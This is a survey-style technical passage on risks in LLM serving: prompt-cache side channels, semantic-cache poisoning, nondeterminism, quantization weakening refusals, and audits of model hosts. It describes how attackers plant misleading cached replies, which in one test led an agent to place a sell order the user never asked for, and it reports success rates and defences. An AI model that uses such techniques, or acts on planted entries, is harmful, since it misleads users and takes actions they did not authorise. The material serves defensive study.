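Some laboratory results are still alarming. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) lists three published attacks that reconstruct other users' prompts, with success rates of up to 100% on unprotected servers running vLLM or SGLang. Gu and colleagues tried to extract prompts and failed. Pennas and colleagues simulated an attack on public collections of prompts, with results in between. They found personal information in 19% to 27% of prompts from chat logs and in 76% of those from a collection used for instruction training.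 The 76% figure overstates the privacy risk because it includes prompts such as a request to summarise an article about Barack Obama's visit to Berlin. A language model that guessed the hidden details eventually recovered them in 23% to 53% of the prompts that had any, but succeeded on its first guess in only about 3%. These recovery rates assume that the attacker can always tell whether a guess hit the cache.

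Outsiders therefore seem more likely to confirm a guess about a prompt than to steal a whole one. Someone who already knows most of a prompt, because it is a standard form or a leaked document, could confirm that it is in use or work out which of a few candidates for one missing detail is correct.

The time available for this has grown. When OpenAI introduced prompt caching, it typically cleared entries after 5 to 10 minutes of inactivity and always within an hour. For GPT-5.6 and later models, it keeps entries for at least 30 minutes, and customers can pay for 12 hours.

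### What isolation costs

OpenAI's prices make the cost easy to work out for an application that gives each customer a separate cache key. Writing a prefix to the cache costs w = 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it costs r = 0.1 times on most recent models. If N customers each send k requests with the same long instructions while the cache is alive, the cost in units of one normal reading is

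shared: w + (Nk − 1)r

separate: N(w + (k − 1)r)

Separate caches cost (N − 1)(w − r) more than a shared one, so each customer after the first adds 1.15 units, however many requests they send. With ten customers sending one request each, separate caches raise the cost of the instructions from 2.15 to 12.5 units, which is more than the 10 units it would cost not to cache at all. If each of the ten sends a hundred requests, the cost rises from about 101 to 112 units, or 10%. Separating caches therefore raises costs proportionally more for services with many occasional users than for those with a few busy ones.

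Computing capacity follows a similar pattern. In Sun and Xiao's tests, isolating caches by account kept about 95% of the throughput of unrestricted sharing. The loss would be greater where customers have more text in common. Pennas and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to 30% of requests began with the same text as another user's request. Their own defence, *CacheSolidarity*, achieved up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than isolating every user.

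The defence from Pennas and colleagues lets users share the cached opening of a prompt until a second user reuses it, then blocks others from reusing what follows. This leaves the first reuse unprotected, which they accept because first guesses seldom succeed. Sun and Xiao object that the first request is the one that matters, because it already reveals whether the text was cached and then puts the text in the cache. Their objection is stronger for whole documents, where the outsider has a copy and needs only one try, than for a name or account number that takes many guesses. Addagada would leave common instructions shared and add a customer-specific salt where prompts start to differ, which keeps 93% of the benefit of sharing, by an estimate in the paper. That works if the operator can tell where the private part begins. *Mirage* (2026) also objects that defences that isolate only text classified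 as sensitive still force that text to be recomputed for harmless users.

Sun and Xiao's own system keeps one cache for everybody and hides the hits. When a request matches text from outside its group, the server uses the stored states but delays the reply until it would have been ready without them. The advantage fell to 0.07 or less, and throughput was up to 98% of that under unrestricted sharing, higher than with isolation by account. The tests used an 8-billion-parameter model on at most eight real servers, so the figures may not carry over to a commercial service. Token counts and bills must also hide the hit, or they would reveal it, so the sender waits as long and pays as much as if there had been no match, and the operator keeps the saving.

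## Semantic caches that reuse one user's answer for another

Unlike a prompt cache, which still has the model write every reply, a semantic cache skips the model and gives one person's finished reply to the next person who asks something similar. The main worry is that the reply won't fit the new question, either by accident or because somebody planted it, whereas with a prompt cache the main worry is what a stranger could learn about someone's prompt.

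### How the cache picks a reply

As AWS's *Overview of semantic caching* explains, the system returns an earlier reply when the embeddings of the old and new questions are similar enough, that is, when their similarity reaches the threshold θ. (AWS is Amazon's cloud business.)

GPTCache, the largest open-source semantic cache, works in two stages. It picks a few candidates by embedding, then uses a slower, more accurate model to score them and returns the best one if it scores at least 0.8. By default it holds 1,000 entries. AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Alibaba offer simpler versions. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these use one embedding model for both stages, with a default threshold of 0.75 at AWS and typically 0.8 elsewhere.

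Suppose the shop from the earlier example accepts returns for 30 days. One customer asks, "Can I return a jacket after 14 days?", and the model says yes. The next customer asks the same about 40 days. The questions differ by one number, so their embeddings are probably very close, and the cache gives her the stored yes. A third customer types, "Is two weeks too long to bring back a coat?" The stored yes is right for him, but his wording has much less in common with the stored question. If his question scores lower than the 40-day one, no threshold works for both customers, because any θ low enough to give him the stored answer also gives it to her, and for her it is wrong.

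Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, call a cache hit valid only if the stored answer fully satisfies the new question, including its facts, constraints and instructions. An embedding compresses text of any length into a fixed number of values, so it can lose the detail that decides the answer. A better way of comparing two embeddings can't recover a detail missing from both. Even an identical question can produce an invalid hit if the stored answer is wrong. If the model once named the Matterhorn as the tallest mountain in the Alps (it's Mont Blanc), everyone who asks gets that answer until the entry expires.

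The model's training to refuse dangerous requests has no effect on a cache hit, because the model doesn't run. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Query Similarity*, point out that a reply may be safe only for a person with a certain authorisation, or only while some fact holds. The cache could give that reply to someone without the authorisation. It can also reuse a refusal wrongly. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen program might get the refusal that the model gave to a question about violence. In systems that retrieve documents, the model at least reads the retrieved text before it answers.

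A semantic cache can also spoil a safety evaluation. Testers often reword a risky request many times to see whether the model keeps refusing. If they send the versions through an endpoint with a semantic cache, the cache may return the first reply for every version.

### How often ordinary hits are wrong

AWS's *Impact and benchmarks* describes a test on 63,796 real questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and paraphrases of them. AWS started with an empty cache and used its own Titan embeddings, with Claude 3 Haiku as the model. Portkey's *Semantic caching thresholds and why they matter* reprints the results. The last column below can be calculated from the other two.

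| Threshold | Questions answered from the cache | Accuracy of those replies | Wrong cached replies per 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 23.5% | 92.1% | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 56.0% | 92.6% | 4.1 |
| 0.90 | 74.5% | 92.3% | 5.7 |
| 0.80 | 87.6% | 91.8% | 7.2 |
| 0.75 | 90.3% | 91.2% | 7.9 |

Accuracy barely changes when the cache is loosened, so Portkey concludes that operators can reuse far more replies without much loss of quality. But a looser cache also serves many more replies, so the number of wrong ones roughly quadruples. Some of these errors probably have nothing to do with the cache. Accuracy was only 92.1% even at a similarity threshold of 0.99, where the questions have to be nearly identical, so the model or the grading may have been at fault, and a fresh reply might also have been wrong.

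Zhang, Yao and colleagues replayed the same collection of prompts with very different results, as only 15.8% of hits were valid at a threshold of 0.90. They used another embedding model, e5, which gives high scores even to loosely related texts. They also counted a hit as valid only if the benchmark put both prompts in the same class of equivalent questions, which may be a stricter standard than AWS's. Either way, a threshold of 0.90 means little unless the operator also names the embedding model. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) evaluates 19 models on 74,265 queries and reports that a model may rank good matches above bad ones and still lose precision once someone sets a single cutoff.

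Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, measured the share of all questions that get a wrong stored reply, which is the number an operator should care about. They tested limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2% on five streams of chat, classification and search prompts, with no attacker involved. Fixed similarity thresholds of 0.97 to 0.99 exceeded the limit in five or six of the 15 combinations of limit and stream. At 0.97, the worst error rate was ten times the 0.5% limit, or about one question in 20. Tuning the threshold on the first tenth of the traffic didn't solve the problem, because when the topics later changed, the error rate ended at more than 11 times a 1% limit. A cache that passes a test at launch may therefore fail it later.

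Their own cache, Surplus, therefore keeps checking. It sends a random share φ of would-be hits to the model anyway and compares the fresh reply with the stored one. If A of the checked hits turn out to be wrong, the estimated number of wrong replies that users have received is

A × (1 − φ)/φ

With φ at 5% and ten errors found, the estimate is 190. The estimate is right on average regardless of the order in which questions arrive, because Surplus checks hits at random. When the estimate exceeds the limit, Surplus becomes stricter. Surplus stayed within the limit in all 15 combinations. vCache, an earlier system that learns a separate rule for each entry, did so in 14 but passed up many safe hits. Neither system can detect an error that the model would repeat in its fresh reply.

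Stored replies can also be better than fresh ones. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) argues that in a medical assistant, for example, using a vetted answer instead of a newly generated one "strictly elevates safety and reliability". Its system, Krites, has a language model judge near misses in the background, so that later users can get the vetted answer. In simulations, this increased the share of requests that received vetted answers by up to 136% for chat and 290% for search. But "strictly" overstates the benefit, because a vetted answer to a different question is still the wrong answer. When Cui and colleagues ran Krites on their streams, it exceeded the error limit in nine of 15 combinations.

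### Loose matching and planted entries

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, trace the confusion to a conflict between matching similar questions and keeping different ones apart. Ordinary software often looks data up by a hash, a short code calculated from the data. With a good hash function, changing one character changes the whole code, which makes it very hard to find two inputs with the same code. A semantic cache has to give similar questions similar codes, because it saves money by reusing answers between them. Looser matching avoids more model calls but also mixes up more questions.

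They also derive a minimum for the errors. Let h be the share of questions that hit the cache and v the share for which the stored reply would be correct. Then

P(wrong | hit) ≥ 1 − v/h

If a cache's stored replies suit 60% of questions and the operator loosens the matching threshold until 90% of questions hit, at least a third of the hits must be wrong, because at most 60 of every 90 hits can be right. This calculation gives no useful minimum for a cautious cache, whose hit rate is below the share of questions its stored replies suit. It also doesn't measure how easily an attacker could cause a wrong hit.

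Someone with ordinary access to a service can get the model to produce a misleading reply, which the cache then stores under a question similar to one that other people ask. Two groups ran experiments to measure how often this works. Wu, Wang and colleagues counted the attempts in which the cache returned the planted message for the target question. Zhang, Liu and colleagues counted the harmless questions that matched a planted entry, and the table gives results for the better of their two methods.

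| Semantic cache | Wu, Wang and colleagues | Zhang, Liu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPTCache | 88% | 87% |
| AWS | 82% | 81% |
| Azure | 89% | 88% |
| Alibaba | 87% | not tested |

A third group, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), reached 75% on GPTCache at a threshold of 0.8 in *Cache Me, Catch You*. The agreement among the three groups is fairly convincing. Wu, Wang and colleagues also found that a planted entry usually matched paraphrases of its target, and that raising the threshold made little difference until it passed 0.95. A threshold that high would lose many of the cache's legitimate hits.

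Wrong hits can do more damage when an AI agent uses the cache, because the entry may contain an action as well as text. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested agents, planted entries cut the share of correct results from 87.0% to 3.2%. In a simulated trading service, a question about market news led the agent to place a sell order the user hadn't asked for.

### Defences

The simplest defence is to give each user a separate cache, so that no one receives an answer generated for someone else. But one person seldom asks nearly the same thing twice, so most of the savings disappear. Microsoft's *Get cached responses of Azure OpenAI API requests* describes dividing the cache as optional for developers, and its example divides it by subscription. If a subscription belongs to an application with thousands of users, those users would still share a cache.

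Filters that look for suspicious questions don't work well. Wu, Wang and colleagues tried three kinds and got average F1 scores of 0.37 to 0.53. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of attacks caught, and 1 is perfect.) Their own check, which measures how improbable the stored reply would be as a response to the new question, scored 0.87. It works less well where many replies would sound natural, as with a recommendation for an obscure product.

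*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also checks the start of the reply. When a question matches a cached entry, a small draft model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh reply, and the cache returns the stored reply only if its first 20 tokens match. Attackers can word their questions however they like, but they have less control over the reply, which has to differ from the honest one to do any damage. Liang and colleagues prove that the check catches this difference with high probability if it appears early in the reply.

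In their main tests, LaCache cut the share of planted replies that reached the user from 79–95% to 0–4%. It kept 93% of legitimate hits with the default models and 85% to 90% with the others. One harder kind of attack still succeeded 14% of the time. When the harmful part came after a correct opening, 17.0% of attempts succeeded, though the planted reply then often contradicted itself. The check takes 50 to 69 milliseconds with a draft model and about 109 without one. The researchers estimate that LaCache preserves 73% to 97% of the computing savings of an unprotected cache. The check also means that a small model processes every matching question. If that model would start with a refusal, a stored reply that doesn't should fail the comparison.

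Zhang, Yao and colleagues check the stored question instead. A planted entry needs a question that resembles what other people ask, plus something extra that made the model give a bad reply. Their defence deletes pieces of the stored question k and tests whether what remains, s, is closer to the incoming question q:

DG(k, q) = max over s of cos(E(s), E(q)) − cos(E(k), E(q))

E is the embedding, and DG stands for *deletion gain*. Deleting words from a genuine paraphrase usually makes the match worse, so the gain is around zero or negative. If deleting words improves the match, those words may be the extra text, or they may be a harmless instruction such as "please answer briefly". A second check therefore looks for effects of the deleted words on the stored reply, and the cache rejects the hit only when both checks flag it. On questions with such harmless instructions, deletion gain alone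 rejected 47.7% to 94.3% of valid hits, while the two checks together rejected 5.7% to 12.9%.

With the alarm set to reject 5% of valid hits, this defence blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of planted entries, depending on the class of attack. In the hardest class, the share of attempts that ended in a bad reply fell from 30.0% to 0.6%. So few attempts succeeded despite the 82.0% block rate because nearly all the missed entries either never matched a question or contained no bad reply. Zhang, Yao and colleagues ran other defences on the same roughly 2,400 entries. The table gives each defence's worst result across three classes of attack.

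| Defence | Lowest share of entries blocked | Highest share of attacks that still succeeded | Added time per hit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stricter threshold | 24.0% | 48.6% | none |
| Secret text added to every question | 37.5% | 27.6% | none |
| LaCache | 36.8% | 44.9% | 108.5 ms |
| Language model as judge | 69.5% | 23.6% | 4,440 ms |
| Deletion gain with reply check | 82.0% | 2.6% | 0.02 ms |

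LaCache does far worse here than in the tests in its own paper, and the Matterhorn example shows why. "The tallest mountain in the Alps is the Matterhorn" differs from the correct sentence only at the end, so an embedding model represents the two openings almost identically. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover such subtle misinformation, but think this misinformation has limited value to an attacker. That seems doubtful in medicine or finance, where one wrong number can be enough to cause harm.

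With a smaller embedding model, the deletion defence blocked only 70.5% of the hardest class of attacks, and attackers who knew how it worked still succeeded in up to 8.7% of attempts. It also does little about accidental mismatches. On the Chatbot Arena prompts it rejected 30.6% of hits, although 84.2% were invalid. By a rough calculation from these figures, nearly four in five of the replies it let through would have been wrong for the question.

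**SafeCache**, proposed by Pan and colleagues, addresses both problems by treating reuse as a routing decision. It uses similarity only to find a candidate reply in the cache. It then lists the conditions that make the reply safe to reuse, such as whose data it concerns, what the user may see and the latest tool result, and checks the new request for each one. The average mismatch becomes a risk score. An explicit contradiction blocks direct reuse whatever the score, because an average can hide a single fatal conflict. SafeCache reuses low-risk replies directly, sends borderline ones (at most 16% or 30% of candidates) to a verifier model, and has the main model answer the remaining requests afresh.

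Pan and colleagues compared SafeCache with other caches on 3,225 pairs of requests in which something relevant had changed, including cases where a refusal might no longer be right. Of the stored replies that SafeCache reused, 0.18% to 0.42% were unsafe, compared with 10% to 21% for GPTCache. SafeCache took about 0.6 times as long as a system with no cache, and in a separate test it let through none of the planted entries. The best competitor, vCache, came closer to SafeCache. At its strictest setting, 0.8% of the replies it reused were unsafe, with almost the same amount of safe reuse and the same time. These percentages are not estimates of the error rate in live traffic, because the researchers chose pairs that would expose unsafe reuse.

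### Laboratory caches and real ones

Wu, Wang and colleagues made the cloud attacks work on commercial products, but only in copies they ran themselves, so no outsiders were affected. They kept each service's default settings and simulated the other users with questions from public trivia and search collections. Real conversations are longer and more personal than trivia questions, which should make accidental and planted matches rarer. Short expiry times also help. Alibaba's default removes an entry after 10 seconds, and Microsoft's example keeps one for 60. The researchers accept that heavy traffic can push a planted entry out quickly, but argue that even occasional hits add up on a popular topic.

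Some of this research also overstates how widely these caches are shared. Liang and colleagues write that studies confirm semantic caching across customers in production, but the audit they cite, by Gu and colleagues, measured prompt caches, not semantic ones. The vendor pages they also cite show that the products exist, but not who shares the caches. AWS, Azure and Alibaba offer semantic caching as a feature that developers add to their own applications, so a planted entry would reach other users of the same application but not the cloud provider's other customers. The most exposed services are probably public ones, like the shop's chatbot, that answer short, common questions from one cache with a long expiry time.

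None of these studies reports an attack on a live service or a user receiving a planted reply. The closest known incident is Portkey's collision of July 2025, which was accidental. GPTCache adopted fixes that Wu, Ying and colleagues proposed. Alibaba confirmed the risk and promised a warning in its documentation, while AWS and Microsoft were still investigating when Wu, Wang and colleagues published.

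The lack of known victims is only weak evidence of safety, because people can mistake a wrong stored reply, like a misdelivered one, for a model's error. Ordinary wrong hits are common when researchers replay real questions, so they almost certainly occur in live services too. AWS's accuracy figures come from such a replay, not from its customers' traffic. An operator could estimate the real rate with the method from Surplus, which is to send a small random sample of hits to the model, at the cost of the extra calls.

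## Same weights, different outputs: numerical settings and hosts

A semantic cache can return a wrong reply because the model never runs, but replies also vary when the model does run with the same weights and the same prompt. Testers can remove the deliberate randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always take the highest-scoring token (*greedy decoding*). Even then, the same prompt often produces different replies, though in theory it should produce the same one every time.

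### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the total of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, and a second 4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs) round in the same way, but in binary. Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format with only two or three decimal digits of precision.

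Such errors matter when two tokens are almost tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) report that a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. The model conditions each new word on the ones it has already written, so the rest of the reply can differ too.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the differences to parallel computing, in which a GPU may add numbers in whatever order its threads finish. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, quotes their explanation but argues that the main cause is the changing size of the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same answer each time, but the server divides up its sums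 differently for small and large batches. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so their traffic can change a reply even though their text does not enter it.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to *batch-invariant* kernels (GPU programs that add in the same order whatever the batch size), all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with these kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar optional mode for the serving engine SGLang.

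The effect doesn't grow steadily with batch size. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports one prompt for which a batch of 8 changed the reply at token 58, while batches of 32 and 128 gave the same text as running the prompt alone.

Hardware and batch size can also change a model's outputs. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations, and its answer length varied by about 9,000 tokens. The competition has 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1 point. Doing the arithmetic in 32 bits removed nearly all of the variation.

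Automated graders have the same weakness. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that testers who use one language model to grade another's replies usually assume the grades are repeatable. In all these cases the arithmetic works as designed, unlike in one of Anthropic's three serving errors of August and September 2025, when a compiler bug corrupted token choice.

### How a prompt cache changes replies

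A working prompt cache can slightly change the probability of a reply, although the mixture formula left such caches out on the assumption that they don't. A cache hit leaves fewer tokens to compute, which changes the shape of the calculation and probably the order in which numbers are added, even if nobody else is using the server.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect with everything else held fixed, using greedy decoding, the same random seed and one request at a time. The main workload was 80 episodes from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, each taking about ten requests, in which a model completes a multi-turn task by calling software tools. The researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B in ten configurations, which covered two serving engines (llama.cpp and vLLM) and weights stored at 16, 8, 4 or 3 bits.

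With the cache off, a second run reproduced the first in all ten configurations, down to the probability of every token. Turning the cache on changed between 36% and 91% of episodes, depending on the configuration. An episode counted as changed if even one token differed, so many of the changed replies may have meant the same thing as the originals. But the first difference usually came early, in one of the first four requests, and a changed tool call can alter everything that follows.

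The researchers then repeated the comparison for Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp, running the episodes in ten random orders. They also gave the model individual school mathematics problems.

| Weights of Qwen2.5-7B | Agent episodes that the cache changed | Single mathematics answers that the cache changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 37.4% | 3.5% |
| 8-bit | 59.5% | 44.5% |
| 4-bit | 82.5% | 45.4% |
| 3-bit | 77.1% | 48.0% |

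Low-precision weights produced only about 1.2 times as many near-ties, but the cache shifted the gap between the top two tokens 4.9 times as much at 3 bits as at 16. To find out why, the researchers converted the 4-bit weights back into a 16-bit file, which kept their rounded values but made llama.cpp use its 16-bit arithmetic. The share of changed episodes fell from 82% to 33%. So most of the extra variation came from the way llama.cpp computes with 4-bit weights, and another engine might behave differently.

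Repeating a run with the cache on also gave different results in 9% to 78% of episodes. On llama.cpp, this came mostly from a second cache, on by default, that stores whole conversations. In one test, 31 of 80 episodes changed on repetition with this second cache on, and only one changed with it off. When the researchers restored the cache to the same state before each run, the replies repeated exactly. The replies therefore depended on the request and on what earlier requests had left in the cache, not on chance. Users can't see or control what the cache holds. On a shared service, the earlier requests could be other people's, although the study didn't test such a service.

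None of this made the models measurably worse. In 1,300 comparisons on the mathematics problems, the cache turned 13 wrong answers right and 7 right answers wrong, a net gain of 0.46 percentage points (95% interval −0.15 to +1.15). An early version of the scoring program had rejected correct answers in unexpected formats, which made such changes look about four times as common. The agent tasks can't show whether the models got worse, because the models completed only between 1% and 19% of them.

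The study didn't measure refusals, and it covered only small models on a single consumer GPU. Still, its results imply that if a safety tester sees a harmful reply once and can't reproduce it with the same prompt at temperature zero, the first observation may have been correct. The researchers recommend recording the engine, its version, the weight format and the cache settings with every result.

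### What quantization does to refusals

A 4-bit quantized copy of a model stores each weight rounded to one of 16 values, usually with a separate scale for each small group of weights, and takes about a quarter of the space of a 16-bit original. AWQ and GPTQ are two common methods, among many, for choosing the scales and doing the rounding. Another family has names such as Q4_K_M, where the digit gives the approximate number of bits per weight.

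Operators often check that a quantized copy still does good work and assume that it is also still safe. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested that assumption on six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of the 45 quantized copies, text quality held steady or improved while the rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ. The table gives the largest change in either direction, as scored by an AI judge. (The falls of up to 68 points come from a separate, direct measure of refusal.)

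| Format | Copies tested | Largest change in refusal rate, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 51.4 |

The number of bits per weight is a poor guide to how much a format changes refusals. Three of these formats use about 4 bits per weight, yet one barely changed refusals and the other two changed them a lot in some models.

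Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that 4-bit quantization made one model more likely to comply with harmful requests and another less likely. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request and let the model continue. According to an AI judge, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 18.0% of cases at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits. By the author's own labels, the increase was 19.4 points, with a wide interval of 6 to 33. In the other test, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts and began their own replies. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of them at 4 bits, down from 45.0% at full precision, but it also refused more harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test, nor did any of the 8-bit copies. Q4_K_M, another 4-bit format,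 changed neither of the two models that had shifted.

Kaya tested whether any disturbance of the weights as large as the rounding errors would have the same effect, by shuffling the errors or replacing them with random noise of equal size. These versions moved the models in both directions, with an average effect near zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated effect, and halving them roughly halved it. This is good evidence that the effect comes from the particular pattern of errors, which differs between quantization tools. That would also explain why the two studies disagree about Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies refused harmful requests 21 to 23 points less often, while Kaya's default 4-bit copy refused jailbreaks more often. The prompts also differed, so the comparison is loose, but 4-bit copies of Llama-3.2-3B evidently aren't all the same system.

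Operators can also quantize the KV cache without changing the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested six models on 320 harmful prompts. Refusal rates changed by less than 2 points at 8 bits and by −2 to +4 points at 4 bits. At 2 bits they fell in every model, by 13 to 59 points. Even when the overall rate barely changes, a model may refuse different prompts. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell by only 2.2 points, but the model complied with a fifth of the prompts it had previously refused, so it must have begun refusing a similar number of others.

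Some of that movement is noise. Kaya's 8-bit copies had the same overall rates as the originals, but the judge's verdict still changed for 3% to 10% of prompts. A tester therefore learns very little from finding one prompt that a quantized model answers and the original refuses. Testers need to compare rates over many prompts, preferably with an 8-bit copy as a control. All these measurements are on small or medium-sized open models, and larger ones may be more or less sensitive.

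### Batching has a smaller effect

Batching can change refusals too, but far less often. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, first ran three small models on the same prompts at different batch sizes. Under automated scoring, 0.51% of safety results changed, compared with 0.14% of results on ordinary ability tests, so batching seemed to affect safety in particular. But when the researcher read 63 of the apparent changes, only 17 were real, and most of the others were refusals worded differently. That implies a true rate of about 0.16%, or one in 600.

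Across 15 models, safety results changed about as often as ability results, so a larger test didn't confirm the apparent threat to safety either. Of the changes, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. The rate varied by model, from zero to 2.4%. Models whose wording changed most between batch sizes also had the most changes in refusal, so an operator could use unstable wording as a warning sign.

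A separate experiment varied which other requests were in the batch and found no overall effect. But it could have missed any effect smaller than 4.7 points, and the researcher could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22% of cases. Of the 31 changes with a clear direction, 28 went from safe to unsafe. That ratio is worrying, but the sample is small, and in the 15-model test changes more often went the other way.

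There is less doubt that batching is the cause. When Kadadekar used vLLM to rerun 55 cases that had seemed to change, 22 changed with the standard kernels and none changed with batch-invariant ones. An operator with limited time should still test quantization first, as Kadadekar advises, since its effects can be a hundred times larger.

### One model at many hosts

Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, and each host picks its own settings. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists quantization, maximum prompt length, safety filters and speed among the things that vary between hosts. The study concludes that a model's name isn't enough to identify the service.

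*Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes how users of its Kimi K2 Thinking model reported odd benchmark scores. Many had used the wrong sampling settings, so Moonshot fixed the temperature at 1.0 in its own service. But it then found a large difference between its service and another host on one benchmark, and further testing showed that such differences were widespread. The company worries that users can't tell whether poor results come from the model itself or from how a host runs it.

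Outputs can differ because of the *chat template*, the rules that turn a conversation into the sequence of tokens a model reads. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's results for tool calls with Kimi K2. For best compatibility, it recommends copies of the model with templates updated after a particular date. A host could have had the correct weights and still formatted the conversation wrongly.

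Moonshot's first verifier replays a fixed set of conversations at another host and compares the tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. The newer Kimi Vendor Verifier, released with Kimi K2.6, has six checks, which cover sampling settings, reading text in images, other visual tasks, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The long answers are meant to expose cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find errors before release.

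This is a sensible way to catch broken deployments, but none of the six checks measures refusals. Given Kadadekar's results, a host could pass all of them with a quantized copy that had become much less safe. The comparison also uses Moonshot's own service as the standard, so it wouldn't expose a fault present in both services.

### Testing which model an endpoint serves

A host might also cut costs by answering with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. To detect this, auditors have to compare whole distributions of replies, because individual replies can differ even when the model is the same. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to various hosts with greedy decoding, ran the same models themselves, and never got an exact match.

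Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the best-known method. The auditor collects several replies to each prompt from the endpoint and several from a trusted copy of the weights. Let S(A, B) be the average similarity between a reply from A and a reply from B to the same prompt, measured as the number of positions where they have the same token. The distance between endpoint E and reference R is then

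S(E, E) + S(R, R) − 2 · S(E, R)

Suppose every reply is either "yes" or "no", and the reference returns "yes" 90% of the time and the endpoint 70%. Two replies from the reference match with probability 0.82, two from the endpoint with probability 0.58, and one from each with probability 0.66. The distance is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. It would be zero if both returned "yes" equally often.

Small samples differ by chance, so the auditor needs to know how large a distance is suspicious. One way to find out is to pool the two sets of replies, split them at random into two groups many times, and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the random ones, the test flags the endpoint.

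The test's median *power* (the chance of flagging an endpoint that differs) was 77.4% with about ten replies to each of 25 prompts. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints that offered Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and flagged 11. Some endpoints' outputs were further from those of Meta's released weights than a different model's would have been. The test can't show why an endpoint differs, and it was poor at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

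*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes an alternative that needs only one reply per prompt from the endpoint. The auditor generates many replies to the same prompt with a local copy of the model, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025), and ranks all the replies by the probability the local copy assigns them. If the endpoint runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to land at any rank, so replies that repeatedly land near one end indicate a change.

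Cai and colleagues were less optimistic about such methods. In their experiments, the distance test detected quantization in smaller models less than 20% of the time, much less often than Gao and colleagues had reported. It did better on larger models, but no better than chance when only a fifth of the replies came from the quantized copy. Ordinary benchmarks also missed quantization. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% on one at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. A host that recognises well-known test prompts can also answer those with the real model and everything else with a cheaper one.

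Legitimate differences between hosts also make auditing harder. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, notes that hosts choose different temperatures, default system prompts and penalties for repeated words. The developer of one model the company tested applies such a penalty on its own endpoint. An auditor who allows for these differences needs a higher threshold for suspicion. At that threshold, adapted versions of the distance and rank tests, given 200 requests, never detected a host that sent 10% of requests to another model.

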